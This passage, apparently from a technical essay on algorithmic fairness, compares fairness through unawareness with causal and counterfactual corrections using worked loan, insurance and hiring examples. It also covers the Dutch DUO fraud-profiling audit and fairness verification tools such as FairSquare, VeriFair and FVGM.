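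However, it would be hard to call the score-only program fairer for these poorer applicants, because it would approve 14% of the older ones and only 2% of the younger ones, while the age-adjusted program would approve 14% of both. The score-only program's spread is low mainly because it refuses nearly all the younger applicants, so few applicants could be approved when younger and refused when older. The reversal in approval rates is the more robust of the two reversals in the example. At every income where the lender approves anyone, the score-only program favours older applicants and the age-adjusted program treats the two groups equally.

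### What one example can establish

The loan example disproves the claim that if one program is fairer than another when the inputs are independent, it must also be fairer when they are linked. One counterexample is enough, and it doesn't have to be realistic. Its equations only need to be consistent and its arithmetic correct, and anyone can check both by hand.

An invented model can't show how often such reversals happen. Finding out would require many pairs of real decision programs, a credible causal model for each population, and a comparison of the rankings with and without the causal links.

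Cooper and Bousdira (2026) found related reversals in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, where they study inputs that are linked by logic, so that some combinations are impossible. They ask whether a decision has a fair explanation, which is roughly a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision and includes no protected attribute. In one example, an adoption agency looks at whether a child is the same race as each of two prospective parents, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. They assume that the agency may match children to parents by race but may not discriminate against mixed-race couples.

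The agency approves a couple if the child is the same race as both parents, or if the child is a different race from both and the parents are the same race as each other. A child can be the same race as both parents only if the parents are the same race as each other, so the rule approves every same-race couple and refuses every mixed-race couple. If the analysis ignores this link, approval seems to have a fair explanation when all three people are the same race, because the child matches both parents.

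Ignoring a link can also make a fair decision look unfair. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. The rule appears to penalise maternity leave, a protected attribute in the example. But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so the employment condition already excludes everyone the leave condition would. These examples concern the verdict on a single decision rather than the ranking of two programs, and Cooper and Bousdira constructed them by hand. They show that such errors can occur in both directions, but they don't show how common the errors are.

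*Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) applied a causal measure of discrimination to two real datasets often used in the field. The method adjusts for observed differences between groups before it compares their outcomes. The causal and non-causal results could differ significantly. This suggests that the choice of method matters outside invented examples, but two datasets can't show how often it matters, and the comparison did not rank decision programs.

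Actual credit scores tend to rise with age, as they do in Teuber and Beckert's model. According to NerdWallet's *Average Credit Score by Age*, the average score on FICO 8, a widely used American scoring model, was 676 for people aged 18 to 29 in January 2026 and 752 for people aged 60 and over. The average rises with each age group, and the largest step, from 718 to 752, comes at 60, the same age as the only step in the example.

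But the real link between age and FICO score comes from payment history. The score does not use age as an input, but according to FICO's *Age Before Beauty, Credit Worthiness Before Youth*, more of the younger consumers have a missed payment on file, and on average they missed it more recently. A lender could argue that missed payments are a sign of risk, and that a lower threshold for younger borrowers would cancel a difference it has good reason to consider. Teuber and Beckert's model can't settle that argument, because it has no variable for whether borrowers repay their loans.

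## Leaving the attribute out versus correcting for it

The score-only program can be defended on the grounds that it never reads the applicant's age. Computer scientists call this idea fairness through unawareness: a program is fair if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. An auditor can check for the attribute by reading the list of inputs, and any program that leaves it out satisfies noninterference. The age-adjusted program instead reads age and uses it to cancel age's influence on another input.

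### Engine power and gender

A second example from Teuber and Beckert shows how badly unawareness can go wrong. They adapted it from Kusner and colleagues, whose insurer charges more for red cars. In the new version, the insurer looks at engine power instead of colour:

```
gender         := B1
aggressiveness := B2
engine power   := 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness
accident risk  := 20 × aggressiveness
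```

B1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B2 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose 1 stands for men. Men then drive more powerful cars than women who are just as aggressive, but gender has no effect on accident risk. The insurer wants to add a surcharge when the risk is above 12, which means an aggressiveness above 0.6. It can't observe aggressiveness, so it has to estimate the risk from engine power. Teuber and Beckert fitted two rules to data drawn from the model:

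```
engine-only rule:      surcharge if 188 × engine power ≥ 1049
gender-adjusted rule:  surcharge if 248 × engine power − 749 × gender ≥ 1121
```

The engine-only rule adds the surcharge at an engine power of about 5.58. A woman reaches that level at an aggressiveness of 5.58/8, or 0.70. A man starts three units higher, so he reaches it at 2.58/8, or 0.32. Anyone between 0.32 and 0.70 would pay the surcharge as a man but not as a woman. That range is exactly 3/8 wide, so the fairness spread is 0.375. Teuber and Beckert published 0.36, and rounding probably explains the difference, since their programs work in whole numbers. Moving the cut-off anywhere between 3 and 8 would not change the spread.

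The gender-adjusted rule adds the surcharge at an aggressiveness of 0.565 for women and 0.5675 for men. Teuber and Beckert report that this rule is counterfactually fair. Strictly, it is fair only if aggressiveness is measured in hundredths, but subtracting exactly 3 from each man's engine power would remove the remaining difference.

| Rule | Women surcharged | Men surcharged | Wrong decisions | Spread, causal model | Spread if engine power and gender were independent |
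|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine-only | 30.3% | 67.8% | 18.8% | 0.375 | 0 |
| Gender-adjusted | 43.5% | 43.2% | 3.4% | 0.0025 | 0.3775 |

An analyst who assumed independence would almost exactly reverse the two verdicts. The gender-adjusted rule treats men and women differently when engine power is between about 4.5 and 7.5, and 38% of drivers own a car in that range.

The correction also makes the rule more accurate. The engine-only rule surcharges many careful men and misses some aggressive women, because the same engine power indicates a different level of aggression in men than in women.

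Both results depend on the causal model. Gender changes everyone's engine power by the same amount, so a single subtraction removes its effect. But the age-adjusted program could not remove every individual difference in postal codes. If gender also influenced aggressiveness, the gender-adjusted rule would no longer be counterfactually fair.

### Fraud checks on Dutch students

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claim it while still living at home. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used an unaware points system to help decide whom to check. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the system had three inputs: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near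 their parents got higher scores. DUO treated a score of 60 or more, out of 180, as high risk, and its staff then chose which students to investigate.

In 2023, journalists surveyed lawyers who had defended students accused of this kind of fraud. The 32 who replied said the student had a migrant background in 367 of their 376 court cases, as reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Those cases were not a representative sample of DUO's checks. DUO at first said that origin played no role because the algorithm did not include it, according to Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused*.

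Distance from the parental home was one of the proxies. The education ministry said in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* that national statistics indicated students with a migration background tended to live closer to their parents.

Holstege and colleagues measured the result. Several of them work for Algorithm Audit, which conducted the original audit. The team had no data on individual students' origins, but Statistics Netherlands gave them totals for each combination of the three inputs. They clustered 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups with different rates of high-risk scores, then estimated how many in each group had a non-European migration background.

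| Typical students in the cluster | Number | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, often near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If background made no difference to the scores within a cluster, we can estimate from the table that DUO would have classed about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, and about 18% of other students. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the inputs also vary within each cluster.

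The points system was not the only cause, so an audit of the code alone would have missed part of the problem. Students of non-European descent got more visits from inspectors even when their scores were low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The consultancy PwC, which investigated for the education minister, found that staff carried out more checks in areas with many immigrants (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

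The minister stopped use of the algorithm. In 2024 he apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. A state commission has since advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

DUO might have defended its inputs by showing that they predicted misuse of the grant. But DUO knew the outcome for only 3,179 students, whom it had selected for review partly based on their scores. It also could not easily have corrected for migration background, because it did not have that information.

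### Imposing independence on purpose

Insurers face a similar problem when they may not use a trait such as sex but other inputs reveal it. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, proposed a remedy that sets prices as if the trait and the other inputs were independent. Write μ(x, d) for the expected claims of a customer with protected attribute d and other inputs x. With sums over all values of d, the two prices are:

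```
price that ignores the attribute:  μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)
discrimination-free price:         h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)
```

An insurer that drops gender from its data and averages the claims of everyone with inputs x gets the first price. The weights in that price, P(d | x), are the shares of men and women among customers with those inputs, so x partly stands in for gender. The second price uses the shares among all customers, which are the same for every x.

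Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented health insurance data, in which women account for 264 units of exposure (such as years of cover) and men for 325. The table gives claims per unit.

| | Women | Men | Price ignoring gender | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32/133 = 0.241 | 4/24 = 0.167 | 36/157 = 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 28/131 = 0.214 | 48/301 = 0.159 | 76/432 = 0.176 | 0.184 |

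For smokers, the discrimination-free price is 0.241 × 264/589 + 0.167 × 325/589 = 0.200. The price that ignores gender is higher because 85% of the smokers are women, who claim more often whether or not they smoke. Ignoring gender makes smoking appear to add 0.053 claims. With the same mix of men and women among smokers and non-smokers, smoking adds only 0.016.

Women still pay more on average because half of them smoke, compared with only 7% of men. The average discrimination-free price is 0.192 for women and 0.185 for men, a smaller gap than when gender is ignored (0.203 and 0.180). The discrimination-free prices also bring in slightly too little money, enough for 110.77 claims when there were 112. Lindholm and colleagues show that the insurer can fix this by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8%.

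The earlier analyses assumed that the inputs were independent in the population, which could be false. Here, treating them as independent is only a way of choosing weights. Smoking and gender are still linked among the customers, which is why the average prices differ.

Correcting for gender can even widen the price gap between men and women. *What is fair?* (2024), by the same four authors, describes a portfolio in which the men are older on average and claims rise with age. When age and gender were strongly linked, the gap was wider under discrimination-free prices than under prices that ignored gender.

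Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Lindholm and colleagues argue against requiring equal average prices in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022). Suppose an input predicts claims equally well at two insurers but is correlated with gender only among the first insurer's customers. Demographic parity would stop the first insurer from using the input but allow the second to use it, which would distort the market. This argument is good if the input really drives claims but weaker if the input is itself a product of unfair treatment, and the insurer can't tell from the formula which is the case.

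The formula also leaves the attribute's influence on the other inputs in place. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), which extends the method, overstates its effect by describing it as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of the attribute. In the car insurance model, suppose a man and a woman both have an aggressiveness of 0.5 and therefore an accident risk of 10, but his engine power is 7 and hers is 4. Half of the drivers are men at every engine power between 3 and 8, so engine power doesn't help predict gender in that range. The two formulas therefore give the same price, 2.5 × engine power − 3.75, and he pays 13.75 while she pays 6.25.

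An insurer that could measure aggressiveness directly would not need to correct for gender. *What is fair?* mentions recorded driving data as a possible example of such a measure. If gender did not improve claim predictions once the insurer had this data, a price that ignored gender would be free of proxy discrimination.

### Averaging a model's predictions

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a similar correction for models that an organisation can use but not retrain. It runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of a two-valued protected attribute, and averages the results:

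f̂(x) = ½ × (f(x, 0) + f(x, 1))

This is the discrimination-free formula with a weight of one half for each group. The new prediction depends only on x, so it satisfies noninterference. Arévalo and Oliva prove that it also satisfies demographic parity if the groups are the same size and x is independent of the attribute. Of these two conditions, the proof requires only independence. Under that condition, a model that had never used the attribute would also satisfy demographic parity.

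Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that the other inputs are often correlated with the attribute in real data, but argue that the method still helps in practice. They tested it with three kinds of model on three standard datasets: Adult (used to predict income), COMPAS (used to predict reoffending) and German Credit. The table shows the percentage-point gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, before and after averaging.

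| Dataset and attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| COMPAS, race | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German Credit, age | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

The gap shrank in all nine cases, by about 5% to 53%, but never disappeared. Accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point. Averaging removes only the part of the gap that comes from the model's direct use of the attribute, so the size of the reduction depends on how heavily the model relied on that attribute.

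Arévalo and Oliva compared averaging with the original models and with three other corrections, but not with models trained without the attribute. Their results therefore can't confirm that averaging works better than leaving the attribute out. The smoking example gives a reason to expect that it does, since a model trained without gender would learn to use smoking as a proxy.

Averaging can also make a fair rule unfair. The exact version of the gender-adjusted insurance rule subtracts 3 from each man's engine power and has a spread of 0. It surcharges women with an engine power of 4.8 or more and men with 7.8 or more. After averaging, every driver below 4.8 avoids the surcharge, every driver above 7.8 pays it, and those in between get a score of one half. Whether the insurer surcharges all, none or a random half of the drivers in between, the spread is again 3/8. The rule becomes unfair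 because averaging removes the gender information that the insurer needed to interpret engine power.

This contradicts Arévalo and Oliva's statement that their method "cannot introduce new fairness violations". They base it on a theorem about equalized odds, which compares groups among people with the same true outcome. Here it would require equal surcharge rates for high-risk men and women, and likewise for low-risk men and women. According to the theorem, the gap after averaging is at most half the average change in the model's prediction when a person's attribute is switched.

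The engine-only rule is a counterexample to the theorem. Switching gender never changes the rule's output, so the theorem implies a gap of zero. Yet the rule surcharges all high-risk men but only 76% of high-risk women, and 46% of low-risk men but no low-risk women. The theorem does not assume independence, and its proof does not account for the other inputs, which can differ between groups. An organisation that used the bound as a fairness certificate, as Arévalo and Oliva suggest, could certify a program with a large gap.

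### Legal limits on correction

A correction that uses the attribute can itself break the law. EU rules bar insurers from basing prices on sex, directly or indirectly, as Lindholm and colleagues explain in *Insurance Pricing* (2023). The gender-adjusted rule bases prices on sex directly, because at an engine power of 5 a woman pays the surcharge and a man does not. *What is fair?* likewise explains that any method that transforms customers' data differently by group to make the inputs independent of the attribute removes the proxy by introducing direct discrimination.

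The engine-only rule might be lawful, even though it is less fair under the causal model. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm and colleagues report that the European Commission's 2012 guidelines allow insurers to use risk factors that are correlated with sex. The guidelines also mention waist-to-hip ratio, a real counterpart of engine power in the example, as a useful input for health insurance. Lindholm and colleagues point out that this ratio differs by sex, so an insurer can interpret it correctly only if it knows the customer's sex.

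Discrimination-free pricing is easier to reconcile with a ban on direct discrimination. Two customers who differ only in sex pay the same price, because the insurer uses sex to estimate the pricing formula but not to set an individual's price. However, Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that their definitions match any legal system's. The insurer also still has to collect the protected attribute from at least some customers.

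EU data protection law can be a serious obstacle to correcting for ethnicity. It restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health, though not on age or gender. The EU AI Act may allow organisations to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues describe the relationship between the two laws as uncertain.

Leaving the attribute out is not a complete defence in the EU either. Holstege and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination in pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers in Spain, more than 80% of whom were women. An organisation can justify a neutral rule with unequal effects if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

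In the United States, whether an insurer may legally correct for a trait depends on the trait and the product. Insurers may generally charge different prices by age and gender but not by race, religion or national origin, according to a note from the reinsurer Gen Re. States regulate most insurance, so the rules vary by state. Where a state permits pricing by gender, an insurer could probably use the gender-adjusted rule, but a similar correction for race would conflict with the ban on using race.

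Credit law is stricter about sex. A lender that set different score thresholds for men and women could face a disparate treatment claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, even if the thresholds only cancelled a distortion in the score. The age-adjusted program would face the same problem in its treatment of applicants aged 62 or over. The score-only program would not, because under the July 2026 rule unequal approval rates alone do not violate the Act. Federal credit law therefore gives lenders a reason to prefer the score-only program, despite its 19-point gap in approval rates under the causal model.

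## How verdicts changed when verification tools modelled dependence

The two loan programs are small enough to compare by counting cases. Most learned programs are not, so computer scientists have built fairness verifiers to automate the comparison. A verifier takes a decision program and a population model, and tries to prove or refute a statement such as

Pr[accepted | protected group] / Pr[accepted | everyone else] > 0.85.

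The ratio is 1 under exact demographic parity, and the threshold is the lowest value allowed. The "80% rule", an American hiring guideline mentioned in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019), sets the threshold at 0.8.

The verdict covers everyone the population model could generate, not just the people in one dataset. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) imagined a government agency publishing a population model, perhaps based on census data, that organisations would have to check their programs against. They also warned that a mortgage program might be fair for one pool of applicants and unfair for another. Their tool, FairSquare, soon provided evidence of this when they ran the same programs on populations with and without links between the inputs.

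### A hiring program that never reads ethnicity

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, introduced FairSquare with the small hiring program that Akash and colleagues later tested by changing applicants' ethnicity. The population model and the program are:

```
college rank := a draw from N(25, 10), plus 5 for minority applicants
experience   := a draw from N(10, 5)

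hire if college rank ≤ 5, or if experience − college rank > −5
```

N(25, 10) is a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and a lower rank is better.

For majority applicants, experience minus college rank has a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or 11.2, so it exceeds the hiring threshold of −5 about 19% of the time. For minority applicants, the mean is −20 and the hiring rate is 9%. The special rule for top-five colleges adds almost no hires, because nearly everyone from those colleges has enough experience to qualify without it. The ratio of minority to majority hiring rates is therefore about 0.48. Without the five-place difference in college rank, the ratio would be 1.

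FairSquare has to handle programs for which no such shortcut exists. It works in four steps.

1. Translate the population model and the program into a single logical formula. For the hiring of majority applicants, the formula describes every combination of ethnicity, rank and experience that leads to that result. These combinations form a region in three-dimensional space.
2. Fill the region with boxes that don't overlap. The probability of landing in a box is the product of three simple probabilities, one for each dimension. Adding up the boxes gives a lower bound on the probability of the whole region.
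3. Fill the space outside the region in the same way, which gives an upper bound.
4. Stop when the bounds are tight enough to show which side of the threshold the ratio is on.

An outside party can check the boxes without repeating the search, so they serve as a certificate.

The multiplication in step 2 works because the random draws are independent. The applicants' characteristics can still depend on each other, because the population model adds five to the college rank of minority applicants after the draws. Teuber and Beckert's causal model of the lender works the same way.

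Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the program to give experience five times as much weight, and FairSquare proved that the ratio now exceeded 0.9 (it is about 0.95). But the new program hires far more people, because the cut-off stayed at −5. The last row of the table shows what happens if the employer raises the cut-off to keep the majority hiring rate at 19%.

| Program | Majority hired | Minority hired | Ratio |
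|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 9% | 0.48 |
| Original, no link between ethnicity and college rank | 19% | 19% | 1 |
| Experience × 5, cut-off −5 | 87% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Experience × 5, cut-off 50 | 19% | 14% | 0.72 |

Giving more weight to experience reduces the disparity, but roughly half of the improvement in the ratio comes from hiring almost everyone. An employer with few vacancies would still fail the test.

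### Thirteen programs and three populations

The larger experiment used census records. Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 programs to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and supposed that an employer would use the predictions to set salaries. They also created versions of two of the programs that were modified to favour women, bringing the total to 13. They then tested whether women's rate of high salaries was more than 0.85 times men's.

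They fitted three population models to the same records. One treated all inputs as independent. Another was a Bayesian network, a model that generates variables in sequence and lets the distribution of each depend on earlier ones. The network drew a person's sex, then their capital gains, then their age and other inputs. The probability of any combination is a product of conditional probabilities:

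Pr[sex, gains, age] = Pr[sex] × Pr[gains | sex] × Pr[age | sex, gains].

A Bayesian network can describe correlations without being a causal model, because the order of its variables need not match the order of cause and effect. The last population model was the same network with the added constraint that nobody could have more years of education than years of life.

FairSquare reached no verdict on seven of the 39 combinations of program and population within its 15-minute limits. Bastani and colleagues later ran all 39 through their tool, VeriFair, which draws people at random from the population model and runs the program on them. It stops when the chance of a wrong verdict is at most one in ten billion.

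| Population model | FairSquare: fair | FairSquare: unfair | FairSquare: undecided | VeriFair: fair | VeriFair: unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Bayesian network with constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The text of the 2017 FairSquare paper describes the largest decision tree as undecided under the unconstrained network, but the paper's results table lists it as unfair. VeriFair also found the tree unfair, which supports the table.

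Every program passed when the inputs were independent, as Albarghouthi and colleagues expected. With linked inputs, seven of the 11 original programs failed, including three of the four decision trees, none of which read the person's sex. The education constraint did not change any of VeriFair's verdicts.

The four original programs that passed were also the least accurate, at 65% to 74% on the training data, while the seven that failed were all at least 79% accurate. Perhaps the less accurate programs relied less on inputs that differ between men and women, but eleven programs are too few to establish a pattern.

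### A second reversal, in a population fitted to data

The two modified programs passed in all three populations. One was a decision tree changed to give women it classified as low-salary a chance of having that decision reversed, and it lost three percentage points of accuracy. The other was a linear rule with its cut-off shifted in women's favour, and it lost one point.

Albarghouthi and colleagues published the code of the modified linear rule, so its salary rates can be calculated. Capital gains almost entirely determine the result, because the other inputs have tiny weights. The original rule gives a high salary to anyone with gains above about $3,840. The modified rule keeps that cut-off for men and lowers it to about $1,920 for women. In the independent population, average gains are $1,078 for both men and women. In the Bayesian network, the averages are $568 for women and $1,329 for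 men, and men's gains also vary more.

| Population and rule | Women with high salary | Men with high salary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, original | 35% | 35% | 1.00 |
| Independent, modified | 45% | 35% | 1.28 |
| Bayesian network, original | 25% | 38% | 0.66 |
| Bayesian network, modified | 39% | 38% | 1.03 |

This is the same reversal as in the loan example. If the analyst assumes independence, the original rule looks even-handed and the modified rule appears to favour women. When the analysis includes the link between sex and capital gains, the original rule disadvantages women and the modified rule treats the groups almost equally.

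FairSquare's verdicts don't show this reversal because the test checked only for disadvantage to women, so both rules passed in the independent population. If the test had also checked for disadvantage to men, the modified rule would have failed there, since 35% divided by 45% is only 0.78.

Unlike the loan example, this population has parameters estimated from real records, but it is still a crude model. It treats capital gains as normally distributed, so about 44% of people in the independent version have negative gains, even though the model has a separate variable for losses. A better model would probably change the exact rates, but the direction of the reversal depends only on men having higher gains than women in the relevant range.

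### When independence overstates a disparity

If a program ignores the protected attribute, assuming independence can only hide a disparity, because the calculated ratio is always 1. If the program uses the attribute, the assumption can make the disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, give a small example that makes this easy to see. It accepts a person if

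P + Q + R − S ≥ 2,

where each variable is 0 or 1 and P is the protected attribute. Overall, 40% of people have Q = 1, 50% have R = 1 and 30% have S = 1.

Suppose first that all inputs are independent. A person with P = 1 needs Q + R − S to be at least 1. If Q = 1, they succeed unless R = 0 and S = 1, so their chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. If Q = 0, they need R = 1 and S = 0, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. This group's acceptance rate is therefore 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55. A person with P = 0 needs Q = 1, R = 1 and S = 0, so that group's rate is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

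Ghosh and colleagues then let Q depend on P, so that 60% of people with P = 1 have Q, compared with 30% of the others. The table adds a case in which the link runs the other way.

| Share with Q if P = 1 | Share with Q if P = 0 | Accepted if P = 1 | Accepted if P = 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

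In all three rows, 40% of people can have Q overall. This requires a third of people to have P = 1 in the second row and half in the third. An analyst who knew only the overall share would calculate a ratio of 0.25 for every row. That ratio understates the disparity when the favoured group is more likely to have Q, and overstates it when the other group is.

In the extreme case, everyone with P = 0 would have Q and nobody with P = 1 would. Both groups would then have an acceptance rate of 0.35, so the disparity would vanish even though the program explicitly rewards P.

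### Links that remain within each group

A verifier can also make the weaker assumption that inputs are independent of one another within each group, while letting each input's distribution differ between groups. According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier verifiers modelled no more dependence than this.

For example, Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2021) tested their earlier tool, Justicia, on a decision tree that uses fitness and income, both on a scale from 0 to 1, to decide who can get health insurance. The tree accepts fit people (0.61 or more) with an income of at least 0.29, and less fit people with an income of at least 0.69. Across both age groups, 41% of people are fit, 93% meet the lower income limit and 9% meet the higher one, so the acceptance rate for everyone is 0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.09 = 0.43.

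People over 40 in the example have higher incomes and are much less fit. Using separate shares for each age group, Justicia calculated acceptance rates of 0.72 for people under 40 and 0.18 for people over 40. The ratio of these rates, 0.25, was close to the true value of 0.26.

Ghosh and colleagues report that FairSquare and VeriFair both gave a ratio of 0.99 on the same problem, even though both tools can handle a population in which inputs differ by group. FairSquare did so in its hiring example, and VeriFair can sample from any population model that a computer can run. Most likely, the population models given to the tools did not link age to the other inputs. If so, the error came from those models, and a user could make the same mistake with any verifier.

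A tool that allows for differences between groups can still reach the wrong verdict if it assumes that attributes are independent within each group. Suppose a program accepts only people who have two qualifications, and in each of two groups, half the people have the first and half have the second. In one group the same people hold both qualifications, so the acceptance rate is 50%. In the other group nobody holds both, so the rate is 0%. Such a tool would calculate 25% for both groups and find no disparity. Cooper and Bousdira found a related problem in their logical analysis, where ignoring a constraint could change the verdict on a decision even if the constraint involved no protected attribute.

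To handle such cases, Ghosh and colleagues built FVGM, which represents the population with a Bayesian network. It covers only linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a cut-off. It goes through the inputs one at a time and tracks how much of the cut-off remains, as in the worked example with P, Q, R and S. Inputs outside the network add little computation because the tool can reuse earlier results. For inputs in the network, it has to try the possible combinations, so each added input can double the computation.

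FVGM and three earlier tools were compared on invented populations for which the true ratio could be calculated. Each population had a two-valued protected attribute and up to four other inputs, whose averages differed between the groups. For one type of linear rule with five inputs in total, the true ratio averaged 0.089 over 100 populations. FVGM's average was 0.094, while the other three tools gave at least 0.233.

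Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to correlations that the other tools ignored. But they drew each input separately after choosing the group, so their test populations had no correlations within groups. The weaker assumption was therefore exactly true, and a tool that used it correctly should have come close to 0.089. The test shows that some tools, as Ghosh and colleagues ran them, missed differences between groups, but not how much FVGM gains from modelling the links within a group, which is its main advantage in principle.

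Part of Justicia's error may have come from how it converts continuous inputs. It splits each input into ranges and gives each range a yes-or-no variable. These variables are strongly linked, because a person's income, for example, can fall into only one range, so treating them as independent would distort the result. FVGM makes the same conversion but can then learn the links.

The size of the error also matters less here because ratios of 0.089 and 0.233 are both far below 0.8, so a typical program in this test would have failed either way. The error of 0.99 on the insurance example was much more serious because it turned a clear failure into a pass.

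### Faster tools and narrower questions

Speed was the main obstacle for the early verifiers. FVGM solved all 100 problems in a test based on five real datasets, while FairSquare solved at most five within 15 minutes each. VeriFair can handle much larger programs because it only has to run them. Bastani and colleagues used it on neural networks with 16 million parameters that recognised and generated sketches. It works poorly when the ratio is very close to the threshold, and in one such case it ran for 96 hours without reaching a verdict.

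*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes a fast tool that gives guaranteed bounds. The tool splits the space of possible inputs into pieces and calculates the range of outputs the network could give on each piece. If every output in that range leads to the same decision, the tool adds the piece's probability to the total. Otherwise, it splits the piece again. In under a minute, it solved problems that FairSquare couldn't solve in 15 minutes. Boetius and colleagues chose to verify acceptance rates because a developer can withhold the protected attribute from the program and so pass a test that changes only that attribute.

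Some current tools still use that narrower test. *NNV3* (2026), a September update to a general verifier for neural networks, includes a fairness component that checks predictions one person at a time. On census data, it certified that 87% to 89% of the people checked received what it calls counterfactually fair predictions. The check changes only the protected attribute, so it does not test the causal definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed. The developers plan to add acceptance rates later. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey from July, likewise describes individual fairness as consistent treatment of people with "nearly identical profiles except for the sensitive attribute".

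Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, criticise research on individual fairness for assuming that all inputs are independent. The criticism is fair for tests that change one input at a time, but it is too sweeping for the field as a whole, since Kusner and colleagues explicitly model the links between inputs.

Their alternative is a logical rule for deciding whether another fact about a person would change a prediction. Suppose a system gives a 27-year-old with an income of 40,000 a 60% chance of a loan. If adding the fact that the person is married leaves the chance at 60%, the prediction does not depend on marital status.

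The rule uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In Ceragioli and Primiero's example, age influences marital status, income and the loan decision, and income also influences the decision. Marital status is connected to the decision only through age. Since the system already has the person's age, adding their marital status doesn't change the prediction. Without the age, marital status would be a clue to it and might change the prediction.

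In general, the rule requires that neither the protected attribute nor the decision directly causes the other, and that the known facts block every path between them. A known variable in the middle of a path usually blocks that path. But if two arrows on the path both point to the variable, it blocks the path only while it and everything it influences are unknown.

Ceragioli and Primiero also want to check several protected attributes together. They describe 680 training records with two protected attributes, each with two values. The favourable outcome occurs in 90% of records for two of the four combinations and 75% for the other two. If the records are grouped by either attribute alone, the rate is 79% for both values. A program trained on these records could appear fair on each attribute and still treat the combinations differently.

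Their rule does not detect proxies, however, even when the causal graph includes them. It measures only what age adds once the lender knows the score, so the score-only program passes despite its 19-point gap in approval rates.

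## When correlations are enough and when a causal model is needed

An analyst can compare approval rates without knowing why age and score are related. The calculation needs only the program and the joint distribution of the attribute and the other inputs, meaning how common each combination is. A Bayesian network fitted to census records was therefore enough to show that seven of the 13 salary programs disadvantaged women. An analyst who has a representative sample of applicants can skip the network, run the program on the applicants' records and compare the groups.

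Counterfactual fairness also depends on the decision each person would have received if they had belonged to another group, which is never recorded. Two causal models can make identical predictions about the recorded data but different predictions about that decision.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, explains the difference with Judea Pearl's ladder of causality. Demographic parity is on the lowest rung, which holds the probabilities we can estimate from records. The middle rung holds the effects of interventions, such as the share of applicants the lender would approve if everyone were 60 or over, which an ideal experiment could measure. Counterfactual fairness is on the top rung, and even an ideal experiment can't verify it, because each person can be observed in only one group.

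### An independent input that still misleads

Independence can mislead even when it is true. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which the protected attribute A and a background variable U are both fair coin flips. The program's only input is

X = A × U + (1 − A) × (1 − U),

and it accepts a person when X = 1. So X equals U in one group and the opposite of U in the other.

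| A | U | X | Decision | Decision if A were different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | accept | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject | accept |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject | accept |
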